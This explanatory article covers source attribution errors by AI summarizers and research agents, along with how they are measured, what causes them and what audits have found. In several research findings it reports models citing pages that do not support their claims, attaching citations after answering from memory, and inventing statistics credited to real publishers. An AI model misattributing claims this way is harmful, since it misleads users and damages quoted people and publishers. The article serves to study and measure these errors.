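# Source attribution errors by AI summarizers and the harms to third parties

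## What is a source attribution error, and whom can it harm?

A source attribution error is a statement in an AI answer that names or links the wrong origin for a quotation, claim or work, or that ties a sourced fact to the wrong person or organisation. These errors are made by summarizers, which are AI systems that find or receive documents and restate them. Summarizers include chat assistants with web search, the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, and research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. A conventional search engine lists existing pages for the user to read, whereas a summarizer writes new sentences about those pages and can be wrong when it indicates, in words or by a link, who said what.

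The error may misinform the user who asked the question. It can also harm third parties, meaning people and organisations other than the user and the system's provider. A third party may never see the answer that names them.

### How a summarizer answers

The summarizer first turns the question into search queries, often several at once. Google calls this "query fan-out" in its guidance for website owners and gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model may search separately for herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention.

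The searches return more text than the model can use, so a ranking step selects pages, or short passages from them. In a typical research version of this step, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*) split Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), fetched 30 for each question and kept the best five.

Next, the system puts the chosen passages in the model's input with the question, and the model writes its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model can draw on both the passages and what it learned in training, and the finished sentence does not show which of the two it came from.

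Summarizers can add links in different ways. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, tested one method, which is to number the passages and instruct the model to cite the numbers as it writes. Another is to let the model write without citations and then search for a passage that matches each sentence. Commercial products may do something in between. Google tells website owners that its models look for more supporting pages while they are generating the response. Parts of an AI Overview carry a link symbol, and clicking it opens a box of search results. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, said these results may be relevant as a reference or for further searching. A reader can't easily tell whether a given link leads to the source of a claim or to more on the subject.

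Research agents add stages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines open-source systems in which a "searcher" compresses the retrieved pages, a "researcher" writes notes with citations from the compressed text, and an "orchestrator" assembles the notes into the report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, since both the content and the citations can change from one stage to the next.

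### Five errors and the people they touch

One invented newspaper article can illustrate every error. The *Eastmoor Courier*, a local paper, publishes a story by its reporter Dana Whitlock about a ferry owned by Brannock Lines. An engineer, Ruth Amsel, tells the paper, "The hull was unsafe in March." Owen Teale, the company's managing director, replies that the ferry had passed its inspection. Whitlock also reports that the safety regulator fined Brannock Lines in June.

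| Error | What the summarizer writes | Whom it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | Owen Teale admitted that "the hull was unsafe in March". | Teale, the person quoted, who seems to confess; Amsel, who loses credit for her warning |
| Wrong publisher or author | The *National Dispatch* revealed that a ferry was unsafe. (The *Dispatch* only reprinted the story.) | The *Courier* and Whitlock, who lose the credit; the *Dispatch*, if the story turns out to be wrong |
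| Fact attached to the wrong subject | The regulator fined Brannock Freight in June. (Brannock Freight is an unrelated firm.) | Brannock Freight, a near-namesake with no part in the story |
| Invented words credited to a real source | The *Courier* called the ferry "a floating coffin". | The *Courier*, the publisher named; Brannock Lines, the company described |
| Real source that does not support the claim | Three passengers were hurt, with a link to the *Courier* story, which mentions no injuries. | The *Courier*, which seems to have reported it; Brannock Lines |

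Other lists divide these errors into more types, including the one in *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), written for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. The five types here are enough to show who can be harmed and how. One sentence can contain more than one type of error, and most types can harm two parties at once in different ways. In the first example, Teale's complaint would be about his reputation and Amsel's about credit.

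The third error is conflation, which merges two entities so that facts about one become statements about the other. Unlike the other errors, it can occur even when every page behind the answer is accurate and every link works. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) studied this in people who share a name, using 500 ambiguous names drawn at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, where each name had 4.6 entries on average. It showed that language models could produce biographies full of true facts that were false as a whole, because the facts belonged to different people. Companies can be conflated too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, reported that an AI Overview confused two Munich publishers with genuinely dubious firms.

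In a borderline case, the answer names nobody. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), which tested language models on questions about documents, calls this attribution drift. In one example, a model turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok. Because no wrong name appears, this falls just outside the definition of a source attribution error. But the speaker still loses credit, and the reader can't judge whether the speaker is worth believing. If the summarizer links the statement to a news site, readers may take the opinion for the site's own, which would make it a source attribution error.

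### Support, credit and faithfulness

A citation can be good or bad in three separate ways. Support means that the cited page says what the answer claims it says. Credit means that the answer names the true speaker, author or original publisher. Citation faithfulness means that the model drew on the cited source to produce the claim and did not attach it afterwards. Much confusion about how well AI systems cite comes from measuring support and talking as if it covered credit and faithfulness too.

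*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition of support, which it calls "Attributable to Identified Sources", or AIS. A sentence *s* is attributable to the source passages *P* that the system supplies with it if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". In the paper's example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and dates the release of his first solo album to November 1968. The claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out is attributable to this paragraph because a hearer can work out his age from the two dates, even though the paragraph never states it.

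Sentences in an answer often depend on the sentences around them. A reader can't interpret "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to. The full definition therefore applies the test to a paraphrase that can stand alone, which Rashkin and colleagues call an explicature. If the context yields no clear paraphrase, the sentence fails without being checked against the source. Human raters were instructed to count a sentence as fully attributable only if the source supported all of its information, so a sentence that changed "only slight details" did not qualify.

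The definition deliberately does not require a statement to be true. If Amsel had the month wrong, an answer that repeated her statement correctly would still be attributable to the *Courier* story. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures.

An answer can fail to credit the right source even when the linked page supports its claim. For example, it might say that the regulator fined Brannock Lines and link to the reprint in the *National Dispatch*. The reprint supports the claim, but the *Courier* gets no credit. An answer can also name the right speaker but misstate what she said, as when it has Amsel calling the hull unsafe "for years." The AIS test checks credit only when the sentence itself makes a claim about it. A strict rater will reject "According to the *Courier*, Teale admitted that the hull was unsafe" because it is plainly false, but has no speaker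 to check in a sentence that names none.

Faithfulness is harder to see because it concerns how the answer came about. Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. The third condition is new. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany and retrieves one document that identifies Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that already knows the answer may write "Berlin" from memory and then look for something to cite. If it picks the first document, the citation is correct and looks faithful. The citation is wrong if the model picks the second document because it contains the word "Berlin". Wallat and colleagues call both cases post-rationalization.

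To detect it, they took short phrases that Command R+, a model from Cohere, had cited in its answers (such as "Emperor penguin"), appended them without context to other documents, and ran the questions again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random one, and 57% of the time when it was relevant but had gone uncited the first time. The paper's abstract presents the 57% as a share of citations that lack faithfulness, but the test measures only how often one 2024 model cited a relevant, previously uncited document after such a phrase was added. The result does make it plausible that a page could be credited with a claim it doesn't contain because its words match the answer. Such a citation is more dangerous to third parties than a post-rationalized one that happens to be correct, which does them little damage.

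### Citation precision and citation recall

Most measurements of AI citations report two numbers, citation recall and citation precision. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined both, building on the AIS test. Recall is the share of statements needing a source that are fully supported by their citations. Precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Under the paper's rule, practically every statement about the outside world needs a source, including "The Pope is Catholic". Neither number is much use alone, because an answer that cited every web page after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

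Here is an invented answer about the ferry, with four factual sentences and five citations:

1. The regulator fined Brannock Lines in June. (Links to the *Courier* story and to the regulator's notice. Both say so.)
2. The engineer Ruth Amsel said that "the hull was unsafe in March". (Links to the *Courier* story, which says so.)
3. The ferry returned to service in August. (Links to the harbour timetable, which says so.)
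4. Three passengers were hurt. (Links to the *Courier* story, which does not say so.)

Four of the five citations support their sentence, so precision is 4/5, or 80%. Three of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 3/4, or 75%.

Partial support needs a rule of its own. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence crediting cycling with better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, where one cited page covers the first benefit and another page the second. Both citations count, because together they support the whole sentence and neither does so alone. With $T_{fs}$ for the citations that fully support their sentence, $T_{ps}$ for the partial ones that qualify in this way, and $N$ for all citations in the answer:

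$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

Liu and colleagues paid people to make these judgments. Gao and colleagues used an entailment check, in which a second model decides whether a passage implies a given sentence. They also made the rule for precision stricter. A citation counts only if its sentence is fully supported, and it does not count if it cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations fully support the sentence without it. The ferry answer also scores 4/5 and 3/4 under this rule.

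Citation recall depends on how a system attaches its links. Gao and colleagues tested a March 2023 version of ChatGPT on ambiguous factual questions. When the model received five passages and cited them as it wrote, its recall was 73.6%. When it answered from memory and software attached the best-matching passage afterwards, recall was 26.7%, although the answers were nearly as accurate.

Scores from different studies are not always comparable, partly because researchers match citations to sentences differently. Liu and colleagues count only the citations inside a sentence. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, let a citation at the end of a passage cover all the uncited sentences before it. An uncited sentence followed by a cited one therefore counts as unsupported under the first rule but may well count as supported under the second.

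### How a wrong speaker can score as supported

If sentence 2 of the ferry answer instead reads "Owen Teale admitted that 'the hull was unsafe in March'," a strict rater finds no such admission by Teale in the *Courier* story and fails the sentence. Precision drops to 3/5 and recall to 2/4. But a checker that searches the linked story only for the words inside the quotation marks finds an exact match and passes the sentence. The answer then keeps the 4/5 precision and 3/4 recall it had when it quoted the right person.

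More sophisticated checkers can make the same mistake. Some split a sentence into small claims and test each one. "The hull was unsafe in March" and "Owen Teale is the managing director" are both in the story, but the split can lose the claim that Teale said the hull was unsafe. The biographies in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* similarly combine true facts about different people. A checker can also miss the error when the summarizer names Teale in one sentence and gives the quotation in the next, if it reads only the second sentence. Rashkin and colleagues' explicature is meant to prevent this, but it works only if someone includes the speaker in it.

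Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, called her country's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". ChatGPT attributed the words to Volodymyr Zelensky, even though the source it cited attributed them correctly. A search of the cited page for the quoted words would have found them. Journalists evaluated the answer in mid-2025 for the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*. Onweller and colleagues test whether each citation's link works, whether the page is on topic, and whether it supports the facts in the sentence. The Zelensky answer would presumably pass the first two tests, and would fail the third only if the judging model counted the speaker's name as one of the facts.

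## How do summarizers come to credit the wrong source?

A wrong credit can enter an answer at any stage. The search may return the wrong page, or the software may cut a speaker's name off a passage. The model may then mix up several pages, or cite one that it didn't use. In research agents, text also passes through several models, and each can drop a name or a link. Researchers have measured some of these causes, mostly in small or older models, but others are conjecture.

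### The search returns a copy or a namesake

If the search finds the *National Dispatch* reprint of the ferry story but misses the original, the model is unlikely to name the *Courier*. A 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University found chatbots citing syndicated copies of news articles in this way. Why a copy would outrank its original is conjecture. A word-for-word copy should match the question equally well, so the choice must depend on something else, perhaps the prominence of the site or whether the original publisher blocks the summarizer's crawler.

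The evidence on namesakes is better. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) presents 36,098 questions built from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the people, places and things that share a name. One question asks for the state where "Judge Day" was born, and Wikipedia has three judges of that name, each born in a different state. On average, a question has 2.9 correct answers, each for a different namesake. When a standard retriever fetched five passages per question, an average of only 1.2 were among those the dataset lists as holding an answer. The search therefore tended to find one namesake's answer and miss the others. A model that receives only a page about Brannock Lines has no sign that the user may mean Brannock Freight.

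A summarizer can also confuse people who share a name. *A Unified Framework for Context-Aware and Relation-Aware Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a question about the birthplace of a man called Paul Walker. One system answered that Walker was born "in Balwyn or Colac in 1927", as if one man had two possible birthplaces. Another system identified several Paul Walkers in the documents. This is a single case, which the paper uses to show the advantages of its own method.

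### A passage loses its speaker

Software usually cuts pages into short passages before ranking them, and a cut can separate a quotation from its speaker. If the cut falls just after Ruth Amsel's name in the *Courier* story, the next passage opens with "The hull was unsafe in March" and goes on to Owen Teale's reply. A model given only that passage may credit the quotation to Teale.

Some pipelines guard against part of this problem. Wallat and colleagues put the title of the Wikipedia page in front of every passage to identify the passage's subject. A title doesn't help much with a news story, which quotes several people under one headline.

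Hirsch and colleagues measured how often cutting a passage from its page removes important context. They took snippets that research agents had copied from web pages and used a model to judge whether the full page supported each one. In one system 3.8% of the snippets failed this check, and in another 6.4% did. These figures cover every kind of lost context, so missing speakers can explain only some of the failures. Cutting plausibly causes wrong-speaker errors, but how often it does so is conjecture.

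Research on summaries of conversations treats crediting the wrong speaker as a distinct problem. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in such summaries, has a category for swapping speakers or referring to the wrong one, and counts this as a form of hallucination. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) puts statements assigned to the wrong speaker in the same category as pronouns linked to the wrong person. This grouping also makes sense for news, because journalists often name a speaker once and then write "she said" for several paragraphs.

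Models can keep people apart when the text makes clear who is who. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) tested two models, from the Qwen and Mistral families, in a virtual world with multiple users. Across 1,939 replies about the person speaking, neither model attributed another user's details to the speaker. When one user asked about another, the Mistral model mixed up five details in four replies, and the Qwen model mixed up none. This suggests that missing labels matter more than a general inability to tell people apart. But the test used personal profiles, which are simpler than a news story in which one source quotes another.

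### Facts from several pages merge

Lee and colleagues also tested what happens when the search succeeds. They gave five models from 2023 the passages that contained the answers, up to five per question, and told them to use nothing else. They sorted the responses into five categories. A complete answer gives every namesake's answer and identifies each namesake, while a partial answer does this for only some of them. An ambiguous answer gives one of the facts without saying whose it is, and a merged answer combines several under the shared name. The fifth category is no answer.

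A question about "Senator Grundy" shows the difference. Felix Grundy served in the US Senate from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. GPT-4 named both men and gave the right dates for each. Both pairs of dates are in the passages, but Llama 2 7B wrongly assigned them to one man, writing that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

Each of the five models merged namesakes in 19% to 23% of its answers. When the prompt included two worked examples that kept namesakes apart, GPT-4's share of complete answers rose from 39% to 59%, and its share of merged answers fell from 21% to 13%. The examples hardly changed the merging rates of the other four models. All five are now old, and current models may do much better.

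The models did much better with one passage at a time. Lee and colleagues scored how much of each correct answer appeared together with the name of the right namesake. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 out of 1 with a single passage, and between 0.23 and 0.47 with several. Part of the drop comes from a stricter test, so the two sets of scores are not fully comparable. With several passages, the models had to report every answer and use the words that tell the namesakes apart, whereas with one passage the shared name was enough.

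The automatic sorting, which relied on matching words, agreed well with a person's labels on 500 answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). It could miss an answer that swapped Felix Grundy's dates with Joseph's, because all the right words would be there. Lee and colleagues looked for such swaps in 600 answers and found none. The most common shortcoming of all five models was a partial answer, which leaves out some namesakes. A merged answer poses a greater risk to third parties because it drops the words that set the namesakes apart. A company like Brannock Freight would therefore be most at risk when an answer shortens both firms' names to "Brannock".

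### The model answers from memory and attaches a link

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+ for post-rationalization, which means answering from memory and then finding a page to cite. They used 1,444 real questions with answers in Wikipedia.

In one test, researchers asked a model who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of an unrelated passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked again. This time the model cited the Nixon passage as well as the original two.

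They repeated this with three kinds of passage:

| Where the researchers added the phrase | Cases in which the model cited that passage for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A passage fetched for a different question | 116 of 936 (12%) |
| A passage that the model had judged relevant but not cited | 273 of 476 (57%) |
| A passage that the model had cited for something else | 290 of 525 (55%) |

These totals leave out the runs in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer, about a third of all runs. Including them would lower the 57% figure to 39% (273 of 702).

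The altered passages might have contained real evidence for the claim, so the published version of the paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), adds a check. The researchers gave the model, one at a time, the 273 relevant passages that had drawn a false citation. It produced the original phrase in 57 cases, compared with 111 when it received the passages it had first cited. They concluded that most of the altered passages did not contain the claim. But the check is not very strong evidence either way, because the model produced the phrase from only 41% of the original passages, a rate that surprised the researchers.

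A model can evidently cite a passage because its words match the answer, but that doesn't show that the answer came from memory. Command R+ could have read "Carl Weathers" in a proper source, written the answer from it, and then cited every passage that contained the name. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe the model answering from memory, and they conjecture that such citations are common.

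Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and added a control. They measured how often the model cited a passage with the planted words, and subtracted how often it cited the same passage without them:

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

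For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is necessarily zero, because removing the planted words restores the original input. For passages from unrelated questions, it was 0.2%. The planted words therefore caused nearly all of these citations, but the citation rates were lower than in the original study. With the planted words, the model cited relevant passages it had not previously cited for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

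The rules of the two tests may explain some of the gap. Command R+ could cite several passages for one phrase, so a planted passage could be cited alongside the real source. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so a planted passage had to replace the real source. They also counted every run, including those in which the planted words did not reappear in the answer. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. After the researchers copied four words of this answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the plot summary instead. This is worse for a publisher than sharing credit, because the page that supported the answer is no longer cited.

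Khan and Bhuyan also raise a more benign possible explanation for these results. A model instructed to answer only from the passages may simply be following that instruction when it cites a passage containing the words. They did not check by hand how many cases fit this explanation.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models answer from memory. They looked for a number, such as a year, that appeared both in a model's answer and in the passages it had received. They changed the number everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. A model had used the passages if it gave the new number and had relied on memory if it repeated the old one.

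Six open models, with 0.5 to 14.8 billion parameters, relied on memory for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that this method could test. The four larger models still attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims taken from the passages. Each of these citations pointed to a page that did not support the claim, because the old number was no longer in any passage.

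Something similar could happen whenever the facts have changed since a model was trained. If the *Courier* reported Teale's resignation and named a successor, a model could still call Teale the managing director and link to the *Courier* story. But this should be the exception. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims for which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original number without any passages, and in 191 of them it still followed the edited text. The error is also more common when the edit is stranger. For the same model, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved a year by two to five years, and 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. A model is arguably right to reject an absurd date, but it should not then cite the page that contains it.

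How a model chooses the citation in these cases is less clear. Abbas and colleagues describe work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who looked inside one model with 8 billion parameters and found that it selected citations by shallow rules of thumb, in parallel with writing the answer. That would fit the planting experiments. *FACTUM* (2026) challenges the common view that relying too much on memory makes citations false. It measured activity in the parts of a model that researchers often associate with stored knowledge, and found that strong activity there went with correct citations. Models do sometimes cite pages for claims that came from memory, but how much this contributes to false citations overall is still conjecture.

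### Names and links disappear between agents

In a research agent, the orchestrator writes the final report from other agents' notes, which may already be missing a name or a link. To find where each error began, Hirsch and colleagues test each agent separately against its own inputs. They assume those inputs are correct so that they don't blame an agent for an error it inherited.

Imagine that an orchestrator receives three notes about the ferry. One says that the regulator fined Brannock Lines in June, with a link to the *Courier*. Another says that the ferry returned to service in August, with a link to the harbour timetable. The third says that the ferry dates from 1987 and has no link. A judging model, GPT-5 mini, checks each sentence that the orchestrator writes:

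1. It copies out every part of the notes that supports the sentence. If these parts do not fully support it, the error is a **hallucination**. "The regulator fined Brannock Freight in June" would fail here.
2. It works out which links belong to which parts and removes the parts without links. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is **uncited input reliance**. "The ferry dates from 1987" would fail here, even if the orchestrator added a link to the *Courier*.
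3. It looks for links on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is **uncited output**. An example would be a sentence about the fine that has lost its link to the *Courier*.
4. It keeps only those parts of the notes whose links all appear on the sentence. If they do not support the whole sentence, the error is **insufficient citations**. A sentence that reports both the fine and the return to service, but links only to the timetable, would fail here.

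A sentence that passes all of these checks counts as correct. The categories don't separate naming the wrong speaker or confusing two companies from making other unsupported claims, so all of these errors count as hallucinations.

The first step in tracing an error in a finished report is to check whether the orchestrator handled the sentence correctly. If it did, the next step is to check the agent that wrote the supporting notes, and so on back until a check reveals a mistake or reaches an original page.

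Hirsch and colleagues applied this to Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on a public leaderboard for research agents in May 2026. They ran 20 research tasks on each system and sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each task. The share with a mistake varied enormously:

| Agent and its output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
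|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, snippets copied from a page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summaries of one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher, summaries across all documents found for a query | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher, notes with citations | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner, outline of the report | 22.0% | – | – |
| Reporter, chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator, final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

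Most agents that handled one document at a time made few mistakes, but AI-Q's summaries of several documents had mistakes in 62% of sentences. This is consistent with older models' trouble with several people with the same name at once. The comparison isn't controlled, because the systems also run on different models. TrajectoryKit, for example, uses a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, for every agent, and its one-document summaries had mistakes far more often than MS-Agent's.

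In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report arose at the orchestrator, although it made fewer mistakes per sentence than the researcher. Many of the researcher's bad notes presumably never reached the report. The method also traces each error back from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds, so if both the orchestrator and the researcher mishandled a sentence, it attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's share of errors was 52.6% in MS-Agent, where the reporter caused the rest, and 100% in TrajectoryKit.

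The systems also made different kinds of errors. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. In MS-Agent, only 11% were hallucinations. Some of its reports cited the internal number of a reporter's note instead of linking to a source, so readers could not tell whose work supported the claim, and the publisher lost some credit. In TrajectoryKit, 95% were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented a precise statistic and attached it to a real source that did not contain it, which attributed to the publisher a claim it had not made.

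Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the models matters more than how the agents are organized. In both AI-Q and MS-Agent, the orchestrator runs on a stronger model than the researcher, and hallucinations make up a smaller share of the orchestrator's mistakes. They did not test this conjecture by running the same system with one model in every role.

The numbers also depend on the judging model. To check it, pairs of graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third student settled disagreements. The automatic labels matched theirs 76% of the time. That agreement is good enough to show large differences between agents, but differences of a few points mean little, especially with only 20 tasks.

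Based on this diagnosis, Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 tasks. One replaced the researcher's notes with snippets from the pages those notes cited, so the orchestrator worked from the original wording. The other added an instruction to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
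|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points and left report quality about the same. The standard errors on recall are 3 to 4 points, so chance could account for some of the gain. Without the changes, AI-Q scored only 58.7% on the 20 tasks of the earlier experiment. Both changes take few resources, and the snippets are especially useful for third parties because text copied from a page is more likely to keep the names in it.

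### Why a real error is hard to trace

All of these experiments depend on seeing or changing what the model receives, but outsiders usually see only a commercial summarizer's answer and links. When ChatGPT credited Yulia Svyrydenko's words to Volodymyr Zelensky, the page it cited had the right name, so the error did not come from that page. ChatGPT may have received a passage without Svyrydenko's name, or it may have supplied the more famous name from memory. The AI Overview that confused two Munich publishers with dubious firms could have started from a search that returned the wrong pages, or from a model that merged the right ones. In each case, only the company's records of the searches and passages could show which happened.

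## How often do AI assistants credit news to the wrong source?

Nobody has measured how often AI assistants credit news to the wrong source in everyday use. Several audits since early 2025 have measured related errors, but most count wrong attributions together with other faults, such as dead links, missing links and factual mistakes. The failure rates they report range from about 4% to 94%, depending largely on what the assistant had to do and what the auditors counted as a failure. All of the audits tested short answers, not research agents' reports.

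### Tracing an excerpt to its article

In February 2025, researchers at the Tow Center tested how well eight AI search tools could trace an excerpt to the article it came from. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and xAI's Grok 2 and Grok 3. The researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied a passage from each article. They used only passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results. They gave every passage to every tool, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

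In March 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* reported in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* that AI search tools answered more than 60% of its queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%.

The researchers checked by hand whether each answer had the right article, publisher and web address. An answer that correctly named the *Eastmoor Courier* but gave a wrong address would be "partially incorrect", and the 60% seems to include such answers. By CJR's count, ChatGPT got 134 of 200 answers (67%) wrong, while The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) puts the share that were completely wrong at 57%. Bad links probably account for much of Grok 3's score, since 154 of its citations led to error pages. The clearest figure for wrong credit is for DeepSeek, which named the wrong source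 for 115 of 200 excerpts.

Some tools also cited republished copies instead of the original articles. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* excerpts, even though the *Tribune* had a partnership with Perplexity. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a copy of a *USA Today* article on Yahoo News. A publisher that blocks a crawler can therefore still have its work appear in answers, credited to another site.

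Licensing deals did not guarantee accurate attribution. *Time* had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately. But ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner, Hearst, also had a deal with OpenAI, and it gave no link for that one. Mark Howard, *Time*'s chief operating officer, told the researchers that the AI companies intended to show partners' content accurately but had not committed to being right every time.

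The tools rarely expressed uncertainty. ChatGPT never declined to answer, and it signalled uncertainty in only 15 of its 200 responses. Copilot, by contrast, declined more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often.

OpenAI and Microsoft were the only companies that replied, and neither addressed the findings. OpenAI said it had worked with partners to improve citation accuracy. Microsoft said it respects websites' instructions to crawlers.

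The researchers acknowledge that few people use these tools to identify an excerpt, which is a serious limit of the test. Someone who asks about a ferry accident will accept any good page about it, and the assistant at least has that page's address when it writes. In the Tow Center's task, only one article was correct. The researchers also ran each query only once and expected that a second run would give different answers. This variation matters little across all 1,600 queries, but it matters a lot for a figure like the *Chronicle*'s one in ten.

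### What journalists found in ordinary answers

In a study published in February 2025, BBC journalists reviewed 362 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity had given in December 2024 to questions about the news, and checked quotations against the BBC's own articles. They found a significant problem of some kind in 51% of the answers.

The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 shared questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", and some added questions about local news. In total, 271 journalists rated about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The published rates come from the 2,709 answers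 to the shared questions.

A problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader or had a similarly serious effect. At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers, and 31% had a significant sourcing problem.

| Assistant | Significant sourcing problem | Significant problem with a quotation (answers with quotations only) | Names the broadcaster as a source but links elsewhere or nowhere |
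|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24% | 11% | 4% or less |
| Copilot | 15% | 4% | 4% or less |
| Gemini | 72% | 20% | 54% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 11% | 4% or less |
| All four | 31% | 12% | 15% |

The 31% figure mostly reflects journalists' judgments of whether the cited pages supported the claims. Answers with no direct link failed automatically, which accounts for much of Gemini's 72%, since 42% of its answers had none. The quotation column comes closer to measuring credit because it covers both the words and the speaker, but it doesn't give separate rates for the two.

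The last column comes closest to measuring how often assistants falsely credit publishers. When CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, asked how fires in Los Angeles had started, Gemini listed causes "according to CBC News". None of its five links went to CBC, and the journalists found the statements in CBC's coverage only in interviews with experts.

The wording of the questions may have encouraged this error. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini credited the named publisher without using its material. If so, people who don't name a publisher would see the error less often. The other three assistants received the same instruction and rarely made the mistake, so the instruction alone doesn't explain Gemini's errors.

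The study's rates could also depend on which broadcasters did the rating. They were judging how assistants treated their own work, and they want regulators to act on the results. Their ratings also varied widely. One broadcaster found significant sourcing problems in 14% of answers and another in 51%, which may reflect differences in language, web coverage or how strictly they judged.

### The kinds of sourcing error

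The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, which accompanies the study, lists 14 sourcing errors in five groups:

| Group | Errors in the group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing sources | No links at all, or none for a key claim | Perplexity named five children of Vladimir Putin without a source, in an answer that cited CBC elsewhere |
| Unsuitable sources | Irrelevant, outdated, satirical, partisan or poorly edited pages; too many or too few links | Copilot reported a current vaccine trial in Oxford from a BBC page dated 2006 |
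| Unsupported claims | The page does not contain the claim | Perplexity wrote that the German news service Tagesschau "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal", which the linked page does not do |
| Sources that readers can't check | Paywalls, home pages, foreign-language pages, invented links | Gemini linked to articles by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that do not exist |
| False accounts of the source | Denying that a publisher covered a story; naming a publisher without linking to it; miscrediting syndicated reports | Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" for reports that the Belgian broadcaster had taken almost entirely from news agencies |

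Several of these errors can hurt a publisher that did nothing wrong. NRK worried that readers who followed the invented links would think it had quietly removed articles on divisive subjects. In the RTBF example, the republisher gets the credit that a news agency should have had, which is the reverse of the *Texas Tribune*'s problem.

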